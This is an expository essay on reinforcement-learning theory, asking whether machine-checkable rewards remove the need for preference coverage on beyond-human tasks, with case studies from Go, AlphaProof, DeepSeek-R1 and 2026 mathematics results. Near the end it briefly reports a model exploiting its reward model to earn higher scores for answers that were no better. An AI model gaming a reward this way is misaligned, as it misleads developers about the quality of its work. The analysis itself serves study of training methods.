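# Whether Machine-Checkable Rewards Remove the Need for Preference Coverage on Beyond-Human Tasks

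## Preference data, coverage and automatic checks

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers come closer to what people want. Much of this adjustment is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people who compare answers and pick the better one, or from a program that checks the answer by running code against tests or comparing a number with an answer key.

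Scores built on a fixed set of human comparisons are informative only about the kinds of answers people compared, and the mathematical guarantees for training on such scores extend no further. This limit matters most when developers want answers better than any person has written, because existing sets contain few or none of them. A checking program doesn't rely on a set of comparisons, so anyone can run it on an answer that nobody has seen before. In board games, where the rules decide who has won, training with such checks has taken programs past every human player. That success does not by itself show that the limit on comparisons no longer matters much.

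### From comparisons to scores

For any prompt $x$, a language model gives every possible answer $y$ a probability and samples its answer from these probabilities. This makes the model a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, and training moves probability from some answers to others. A real model samples its answer one word fragment at a time, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole answer as a single choice, as much of the theory does.

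*Preference data* are records of which of two or more answers a human judge preferred. To turn them into scores, developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

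Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of their comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. It also assumes that a single hidden scale of quality underlies the choices, so it can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

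Training then runs against the fitted scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the recipe behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022. Labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, the developers fit a reward model to the rankings, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises

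$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The hat on $r$ marks an estimate. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy that training started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because optimizing a policy hard enough against an estimated reward will lead it to answers for which the estimate is too high. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which true quality first rose and then fell as training continued.

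### Coverage as a ratio

Where the estimate goes wrong depends on which answers people compared. Call the source of those answers $\mu$. It might be an earlier version of the model, or a group of human writers. *Preference coverage* is how well the compared answers represent those that a target policy would produce, and the usual measure is a ratio of probabilities, target over data:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

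Suppose the target policy gives an answer 50% of the time, and the data source gives it 1% of the time. The ratio for that answer is 50, and if no other answer has a larger ratio, $C$ is 50. A $C$ of 1 means the target and the data source are the same policy. If the target gives an answer that the data source never gives, the denominator is zero and $C$ is infinite.

Long answers make the ratio worse because small differences at each step multiply. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows this in its review of the general theory of learning from fixed records. If the target policy is up to 1.1 times as likely as the data source to take each step, the ratio over 100 steps can reach $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000. Much of the theory avoids this growth by relying on different routes often leading through the same situation. This helps little with text,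 because the situation a language model faces at any step is everything written so far.

### Pessimism and its guarantee

The standard way to learn from data with uneven coverage is *pessimism*. The learner scores each answer by a lower confidence bound, the low end of the range consistent with the data, rather than by the best estimate. An answer that judges compared thousands of times keeps nearly its full score, while one with little evidence loses much more and the learner does not choose it.

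Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method when the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to much more general reward models. Their procedure finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons, and then keeps every other candidate that fits nearly as well. It scores each policy by the least favourable of the candidates it has kept, relative to a reference set of answers, since comparisons reveal only gaps. The policy with the best of these worst-case scores is the output, $\hat\pi$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward that a policy earns and $n$ for the number of comparisons. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

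$$J(\pi_{\text{target}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \kappa \sqrt{\frac{c \, C \, \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $M$ measures how rich the set of candidate reward functions is, and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some score gaps are so wide that the judge's choice is nearly certain, because widening those gaps further would barely change the records. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that rewards are bounded, and that judges choose according to a Bradley–Terry-type formula.

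The inequality holds for every target policy at once. So the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, including the best of them. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and a target with four times the $C$ doubles it. When $C$ is infinite, so is the right-hand side, and the inequality would hold however bad the learned policy was. (Zhan and colleagues use a finer coefficient than the plain ratio, one that can be much smaller when answers share features.)

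A better algorithm would not remove the dependence on coverage. Zhan and colleagues prove that for any $C$ above 1 there are problems on which every learner falls short of the best policy by an amount of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$ once $n$ is large. Leaving out the pessimism makes the shortfall worse. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the policy that takes the highest fitted score falls short by at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of comparisons. In the same case, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

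Developers of large language models use a KL penalty rather than this procedure as it stands. Song and colleagues call the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues computationally intractable, and *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that current methods cope badly with poor coverage and that many are too hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a rough substitute for pessimism because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Song and colleagues are less sure that it is enough, because even when two policies are a modest KL distance apart, the probabilities they give a particular answer can differ by an enormous ratio. Their own guarantee for training with the penalty therefore requires the data to cover every policy within a certain KL distance of the starting point, not just one good target.

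### A best answer that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, P, Q and R, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The data source produces P and Q equally often and never produces R, and judges compare P with Q 1,000 times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Q should win about 73% of these comparisons. If Q wins 731, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(731/269) = 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 1.14. Only differences between scores matter, so P's score can be fixed at 0. Suppose also that the learner knows in advance that every score lies between −3 and 3.

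| Answer | True reward | Fitted score | Lower bound | $C$ for "always give this answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 (fixed) | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 2 |
| R | 3 | anything from −3 to 3 | −3 | infinite |

A pessimistic learner picks Q, which has the highest lower bound. The guarantee covers how Q compares with any policy that mixes P and Q, but not how it compares with R. The learner misses out on two points of reward, and more data of the same kind would not recover them. A million comparisons of P with Q would determine Q's score to within 0.005 but leave R's range unchanged.

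A bolder learner that picks R over Q has no better evidence for its choice. The judges never saw R, so all 1,000 records could have been the same whether R's true reward was 3 or −3. The learner would gain two points over Q in the first case and lose four in the second. Zhu and colleagues represent the condition for a finite list of answers as a graph, with a dot for each answer and a line between any two that judges compared. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through a chain, the comparisons determine the difference in reward between any two answers. R has no lines connecting it to P or Q. New comparisons that include R would fix this, and features that R shares with P and Q might too.

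Some methods even shift probability to unseen answers unintentionally. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy directly from the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Song and colleagues study a case with three possible answers, two of which the data source covers. DPO sets the probabilities of the two covered answers slightly too low, but the error is small enough to pass as a good fit. Because probabilities sum to one, the remainder goes to the third answer. The starting policy gave that answer zero probability, so the KL penalty becomes infinite and the policy's value on the full training objective is minus infinity.

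An answer better than anything people have written is in the same or nearly the same position as R. People and earlier models rarely or never produce it, so a target policy that gives it often has a huge $C$. Training on comparisons may still find such an answer if the reward model happens to extrapolate well, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Scores from a program

A *verifier* is a program that scores an output by a fixed check, such as unit tests, an answer key or a proof checker. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on its own outputs as scored by a verifier. The objective keeps the form it had before, with the verifier's score $v(x,y)$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, where the reward model's estimate stood:

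$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The average of $v$ is the policy's pass rate. Some versions set $\beta$ to zero, so their only training objective is to raise the pass rate.

Suppose a mathematics item is to find the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13, and the answer key is 9. The model writes eight solutions, and the verifier compares the last number in each with 9. If three match, those three score 1 and the other five score 0. One common training rule subtracts the group's average, here 0.375, so each match gets +0.625 and each miss gets −0.375. Training then shifts probability towards the matching solutions. If all eight had missed, every value would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the item, so it matters what the starting model can already produce.

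A coding item might ask for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the length of the longest stretch in which each number is larger than the one before. The tests are a few inputs with known results: the empty list should give 0, the list 3, 2, 1 should give 1, and the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 should give 3. The verifier runs the model's function on each input and awards 1 only if every result is correct, so a function that handles ordinary lists but returns 1 for the empty list scores 0.

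No one compares outputs in either item, though a person had to write the key and the tests. The larger difference from preference data is that the verifier scores the current policy's outputs as they are produced, so there is no ratio with a fixed data source in its denominator. A file of old verdicts would not have this advantage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies such files, in which each record holds a finished attempt and one number for its outcome. Its examples of this kind of feedback include whether a checker accepted a proof. The paper's error bound is again proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, with coverage measured step by step, and its extension to pairwise preferences has the same dependence on coverage. Replacing the judge with a machine does little for coverage unless the machine also scores new attempts.

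A *checkable task* has a verifier that takes little compute to run and measures something close to what people want from the task. Computing remainders and writing small functions are clear examples. A *judgement-laden task* is one whose quality no available program can check, so a person or model has to judge it. Examples include advising a grieving friend and planning the reform of a pension system.

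### Two meanings of "beyond human"

People use "beyond human" to mean either that an output is better than people can produce, or that it is better than people can judge, so they could not reliably tell it from a worse one. A *beyond-human task* is one where the wanted output is better than any that people have produced, whether or not they could recognise such an output.

People can sometimes judge an output that they could not have produced, such as a long formal proof. In a proof assistant, a mathematician writes the theorem in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A machine might write a proof of 200,000 steps that no mathematician would have found or could hold in mind. Anyone who has read the statement of the theorem and trusts the checker can still know that the proof is valid. A thirty-year economic forecast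 is the reverse case. Plenty of people can write one, but nobody today can say which of two careful forecasts is better.

The distinction matters because preference data falls short for a different reason in each case. If people can recognise a better output but cannot produce it, their comparisons would be sound, but the better output is missing from the data. If they cannot recognise it, showing it to them does not help, because their choices no longer follow the reward that the developers care about. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to those choices, then recovers a scale of something other than that reward.

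### The argument in three premises

The argument for setting aside the limit on human comparisons has three premises. Premises 1 and 2 concern tasks that already have a verifier, and premise 3 extends the conclusion to everything else people want.

1. Where an automatic check applies, it makes preference data unnecessary, so preference coverage sets no limit there.
2. Training against automatic checks produces results better than any that people have produced.
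3. Most of what people want from beyond-human systems is checkable, or developers can make it checkable, or it follows from training on checkable tasks.

Conclusion: preference coverage does not limit most of what people want from beyond-human systems.

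## Where the check is right, preference data are not needed

Premise 1 rests on a short piece of algebra. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score that training uses, whether a reward model's estimate or a verifier's verdict, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. Adding and subtracting the two policies' average scores splits the learned policy's shortfall into three terms:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r - s]}_{\text{undervaluation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[s]}_{\text{optimisation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[s - r]}_{\text{overvaluation}}$$

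Undervaluation is how far the score falls below the true reward on the best policy's outputs. Overvaluation is how far it rises above the true reward on the learned policy's outputs. The optimisation gap is how far the learned policy's score falls below the best policy's score. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the same split for multi-step tasks, and Jiang and Xie give a version that compares any two policies.

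### How coverage and pessimism enter

Preference coverage limits the undervaluation. The average squared error over the best policy's outputs is at most $C$, the coverage ratio for that policy, times the average over the data source $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r - s] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[(r-s)^2]} \;\le\; \sqrt{C \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(r-s)^2]}$$

More comparisons shrink the squared error on the data roughly in proportion to $1/n$, which is where the $\sqrt{C/n}$ in the guarantee comes from.

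Overvaluation is harder to control, because maximising a score favours the outputs whose scores are too high. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a list of answers whose rewards the learner knows only through noisy measurements. For any answer fixed in advance, the average of its measurements is an unbiased estimate of its reward, but the highest of many such averages is usually too high. Suppose one answer has a true reward of 0.5 and 10,000 measurements, another has a true reward of 0 and a single measurement, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. A learner that picks the answer with the higher average will pick the worse one about 31% of the time. If there are a thousand more answers with a true reward of 0, each measured once, the highest measurement among them will be about 3.2, and the learner will almost always pick a worthless answer.

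Preventing this with data alone would require records that cover every policy training might reach. Jiang and Xie show that when an output is a path of $H$ choices with $A$ options at each, some path has a ratio of at least $A^H$ whatever the data. With ten options and twenty steps, this lower bound is $10^{20}$.

Pessimism removes overvaluation by construction. Suppose the fitted score $\hat r$ is within some margin $\Gamma$ of the true reward for every output, and the learner uses $s = \hat r - \Gamma$. Then no output's score exceeds its true reward, so the overvaluation is zero or negative. The optimisation gap is also zero or negative, because the learner picks the policy with the highest average $s$. Only the undervaluation remains, and it is at most $2\Gamma$ averaged over the best policy's outputs. This is the bound in the main theorem of Jin and colleagues, and outputs that the best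 policy never gives do not affect it.

In the example, answers P, Q and R had true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The pessimistic learner scored Q at 0.86 and R at −3, so it chose Q. The bold learner chose R as if it were worth 3. Its worst case was that R was worth −3, which would make Q the best answer. We now add a verifier that returns the true rewards, and a model that has learned to give Q 90% of the time and R 10% of the time.

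| Learner | Undervaluation | Optimisation gap | Overvaluation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, always gives Q (R is worth 3) | 6 | −3.86 | −0.14 | 2 |
| Bold, always gives R (R is worth −3) | 0 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| With verifier, partway through training | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| With verifier, always gives R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative optimisation gap means that the learned policy scores higher than the best policy, which can happen only if some scores are wrong. The pessimistic learner's only problem is the 6 in the first column, which is the difference between R's value of 3 and its lower bound of −3.

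### What a correct verifier leaves

When the score equals the true reward on every output, undervaluation and overvaluation are both zero for any policy, and no dataset is needed to make them so. The ratio $C$ mattered only through errors in the score, so it drops out, and the shortfall equals the optimisation gap.

Developers can also measure how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. If the verifier gives 1 or 0 and every problem has at least one acceptable output, the best policy always passes, so the shortfall is one minus the learned policy's pass rate. A few thousand fresh outputs are enough to estimate it closely. A reward model doesn't allow a comparable measurement, because its average score can rise while true quality falls.

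So premise 1 holds as a claim about scoring, but it does not guarantee that training will close the gap. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that with pass-or-fail rewards, the basic training update estimated from a batch of outputs is zero unless at least one output is correct. A KL penalty also keeps the gap from closing, because the policy that maximizes the penalized objective falls short of the maximum reward.

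The derivation requires a verifier that is correct on all outputs, not just typical ones, because training raises the probability of any output that passes, including rare ones that pass by mistake. The verifier must also be fast. One of the systems described below learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself. A person judging one game per minute, without sleep, would need more than nine years to judge them all.

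Training also needs a supply of problems, because the average reward $J$ is taken over prompts as well as outputs, and a verifier does nothing for prompts that training never includes. For example, the rules of Go decide every finished game correctly, and KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing itself, plays far above human level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to exploit KataGo. That opponent won more than 97% of their games by steering KataGo into positions it misjudged, and human players could learn the method. KataGo played badly in these unfamiliar positions, and training on correct results from familiar ones had not fixed that. A verifier removes the need to cover *outputs* with comparisons, but the training problems still have to cover the intended uses.

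Answer keys are also of limited use for getting results beyond human level, because they exist only for problems that somebody has already solved, or at least computed. Training against a key therefore rewards a model only for matching known answers, and any ability on unsolved problems has to transfer from that training. The rules of a game, a proof checker or a stopwatch can score an output even for a problem that nobody has solved.

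### Training with a documented check

Go is the clearest support for premise 2. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that began with random moves. It used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, then improved the suggestions by simulating 1,600 continuations per move. The reward for each finished game was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals in 60 straight online games.

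AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, the scoring method and the fact that the board looks the same after rotation or reflection, but no human games. A comparison network trained on records of human play predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player beat it within a day of training. The scoring check ran during training and measured exactly what the developers wanted, and the resulting player played better than any human had.

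Matrix multiplication is another such case. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, as a one-player game. The standard method uses more multiplications than necessary. The system, AlphaTensor, scored higher for methods with fewer multiplications, and simple arithmetic confirmed whether a method was exact. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a method with 47 multiplications, where the best known since 1969 had used 49. It trained on methods it had generated itself and on randomly constructed artificial examples. As in Go, the whole problem fits in a small formal description, and the system did not need to train on human text.

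Language models learn from far more human material, and the documented cases among them are less decisive. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in the proof assistant Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that its network trained first on code and mathematical text, then on human-written proof steps from Lean's library. A language model next translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and Lean checked whether each attempt succeeded. Mistranslations did limited harm, since the result was still a formal statement with a checkable proof or disproof.

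At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 out of 42, which is silver-medal level. Mathematicians had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and for the hardest ones AlphaProof trained for days on variants of the problem. The check therefore operated during training, which supports premise 1. However, several school students scored higher, so the result shows strong human performance and falls short of what premise 2 asserts.

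DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was also trained without preference data. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model trained only to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers, code that passed tests, and a required layout. They used no reward model at this stage and no worked solutions. On the 2024 edition of a selective American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is above the average human entrant but below the best. The training questions had known answers, so the verifier could only reward agreement with what people already knew.

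AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, did produce new results, but without training its language models against the check. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs the program and scores it, and the best programs become the starting material for further proposals. The system found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where repeated use of the 1969 method takes 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. These results show that a reliable check and many attempts can go beyond earlier human work, but they are only indirect evidence about what *training* against a check achieves, because here the check guided a search.

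### The mathematical results of late 2026

The most striking recent results come from models whose training is largely undisclosed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. Few if any mathematicians could match that range. But these problems have known answers, so a high score shows agreement with results that people had already reached. Open problems are a better test of premise 2, and Astra did much worse on them. Epoch reports that, within a fixed budget, Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

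At the start of August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions took computation that would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price of an existing model. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and afterwards the model translated each argument into Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) adds that the published Lean files contain no placeholders for unproven steps. Here the verifier was applied after the solutions had been found. Its checks give strong grounds for believing the ten formal statements, but they don't show what provided the model's rewards during training.

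In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by the company's account, the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 hours to formalise and verify. In October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two separate proofs. If he is right, the result stands, but the written proof has still not been machine-checked.

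The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The ratio of groups to problems, about 9%, is not a success rate, because OpenAI chose the problems and some of the results it left out may have been correct but not significant enough to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model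 failed to solve.

About 42% of the main results have a proof checked automatically in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, with some errors that may be serious, but he worries about the majority that Lean has not checked.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came less than 24 hours after publication. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that one wrong sign had invalidated a central argument, and that two other manuscripts used the construction built on it. OpenAI revised fourteen more, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims in others. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.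 Human readers may take a long time to find such an error in 722 manuscripts, and few people are qualified to read each one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in or near his field of number theory. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose do not yet count as checkable tasks. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems set by specialists, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the correctness of such arguments as hard to establish without expert review. Translating a proof into Lean removes the need for that review, provided that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

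On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. The proof runs to 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it, and that they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. For now, outsiders have no grounds to count it as a result.

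In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with AI. He published the proof in Lean. Reports differ on its status at the end of the month. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, says the claim was still being assessed, though some members of the Lean community had already expressed complete confidence in it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of the same article, adds that researchers had verified the solution that week. It is reasonable to treat the proof as probably correct but not yet settled.

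If even a modest part of this record survives review, language models have produced mathematics that no person had produced, which is a result beyond human level in the sense of premise 2. The premise also makes a claim about cause, for which there is little evidence. OpenAI describes how its models' proofs were translated and checked after the models had found them, but it has not disclosed what it rewarded in training. That could have been answer keys, Lean proofs, a second model that graded written arguments, or some mixture. OpenAI also has not named the model behind the 722 manuscripts.

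A defender of premise 2 could answer that human comparisons can hardly have supplied the reward, because nobody had proofs of these theorems to compare. This is a fair point about the final outputs, but a reward model or grader that learned from known proofs may still have generalized to new ones. So far, the fully documented cases in which training against an exact check surpassed all human work are games and problems that researchers could restate as games.

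### The human material behind the checks

Training "without human preference data" can still depend on other human data. AlphaGo Zero came close to using none, but every language model in this record began with a large body of human writing, which supplied its definitions, methods and half-relevant theorems. In remarks that Vedomosti relays, Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. Lean's library, from which AlphaProof learned its first proof steps, is also the work of volunteers over many years.

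Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web text used to train DeepSeek's base model included answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained many of its models on human preferences, so traces of those preferences may have reached DeepSeek-R1-Zero before its own reinforcement learning began. This does not undermine the decomposition, which concerns the reward used in training, but it means we cannot learn from DeepSeek-R1-Zero what a model would do if nobody's preferences had shaped the text it learned from.

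People also choose and write the problems. Competition organisers wrote the questions DeepSeek used to train and test its model, AlphaProof's million informal problems came from people, and Google's engineers wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators. It is less clear who posed the questions in the October manuscripts. Infobae reports that some of them are very specific or run against expert opinion, and that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these and suspect the model came up with them itself. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, such a system could supply some of its own problems, which would make one of the conditions on premise 1 easier to meet.

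Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had both been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas in its result. OpenAI denies this.

Released models usually go through a stage of preference training as well. AlphaEvolve's proposals came from Gemini models, and Google's technical reports on that family describe training on human feedback. DeepSeek has documented such a stage in more detail than most. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved problems well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages mid-reasoning, because a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a clear solution and a muddled one. DeepSeek therefore built DeepSeek-R1, the model it meant people to use, in several further stages. It fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples, ran more reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000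 examples, roughly a quarter of which were unrelated to mathematics, code or logic.

The final stage used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for everything else. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model had picked the better answer in each pair, so these were not strictly human preference data, but the coverage limit still applies to them.

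Guo and colleagues report that this stage hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's results in mathematics and code. Its scores rose by 25% and 17% on two tests of general helpfulness in which a language model judges the answers. This roughly fits premise 1, since preference scores added little where a check had already provided the reward, and their benefit appeared in tasks without a check.

DeepSeek used the preference-based reward for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps. The developers found that when they used it for longer, the model began to exploit the reward model, earning higher scores for answers that were no better. This is overvaluation in the terms of the decomposition, and it returned when the learned score was added.

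## What the starting model must already be able to produce

If the verifier is correct, the only remaining gap between the learned policy and the best one comes from optimisation. Training can narrow that gap only by reinforcing correct outputs that the current model produces, so the starting model must already produce some correct outputs.

*Base-model coverage* is how often that starting model already produces a correct output. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that a single output for prompt $x$ is correct. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging the inverse of this probability over prompts:

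$$C_{\text{base}} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\right]$$

For one prompt, the first correct output takes $1/p$ samples on average. A large $C_{\text{base}}$ therefore means poor coverage, as a large $C$ did for comparisons.

The two numbers are closely related. Suppose the target policy gives only correct outputs, in the same proportions as the starting model gives them. Every correct output is then $1/p$ times as likely under the target as under the starting model. This is the earlier ratio with the starting model in place of the data source, and with an average over prompts in place of the worst case. So coverage still matters even with a perfect check. In the guarantee for pessimistic learning, the number of human comparisons grows in proportion to $C$. With a verifier, the number of machine-made samples grows instead, and each sample takes some computation and one run of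 the check. The ratio can also fall during training, because later samples come from a better model.

### How many samples a success takes

The simplest use of a verifier involves no training. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ outputs and returns one that passes. It fails only when all $N$ are wrong, which for one prompt has probability $(1-p)^N$. Since $1-p$ is at most $e^{-p}$, and $e^{-u}$ is less than $1/u$ for any positive $u$, the average failure rate satisfies

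$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p)^N\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-Np}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{Np}\right] \;=\; \frac{C_{\text{base}}}{N}$$

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 3,000 samples give it a 95% chance of at least one success, because $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. The bound is looser, guaranteeing only a failure rate below about 33% when $C_{\text{base}} = 1{,}000$ and $N = 3{,}000$.

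A good average pass rate can hide poor coverage. Suppose a model solves one prompt half the time and another 0.1% of the time. The average pass rate is about 25%, but $C_{\text{base}}$ is $(2 + 1{,}000)/2 = 501$, and nearly all of it comes from the second prompt. If training draws eight samples per prompt, 99% of the groups for the first prompt contain both passes and failures, but fewer than 1% of the groups for the second contain a pass. With a pass-or-fail score, nearly all the computation on the second prompt is therefore wasted. If the model never solves some prompt, $C_{\text{base}}$ is infinite.

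### What next-word training supplies

A language model's coverage comes from its first stage of training, next-word prediction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Coverage Principle* why this stage should prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The loss during next-word training does not reliably predict what the model can do afterwards, and a lower loss sometimes goes with worse results.

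Their alternative measure is the *coverage profile*. Draw an output from the distribution behind the training text, and ask how likely it is that the model gives this output at least $N$ times less often than the text does:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;=\; \Pr_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

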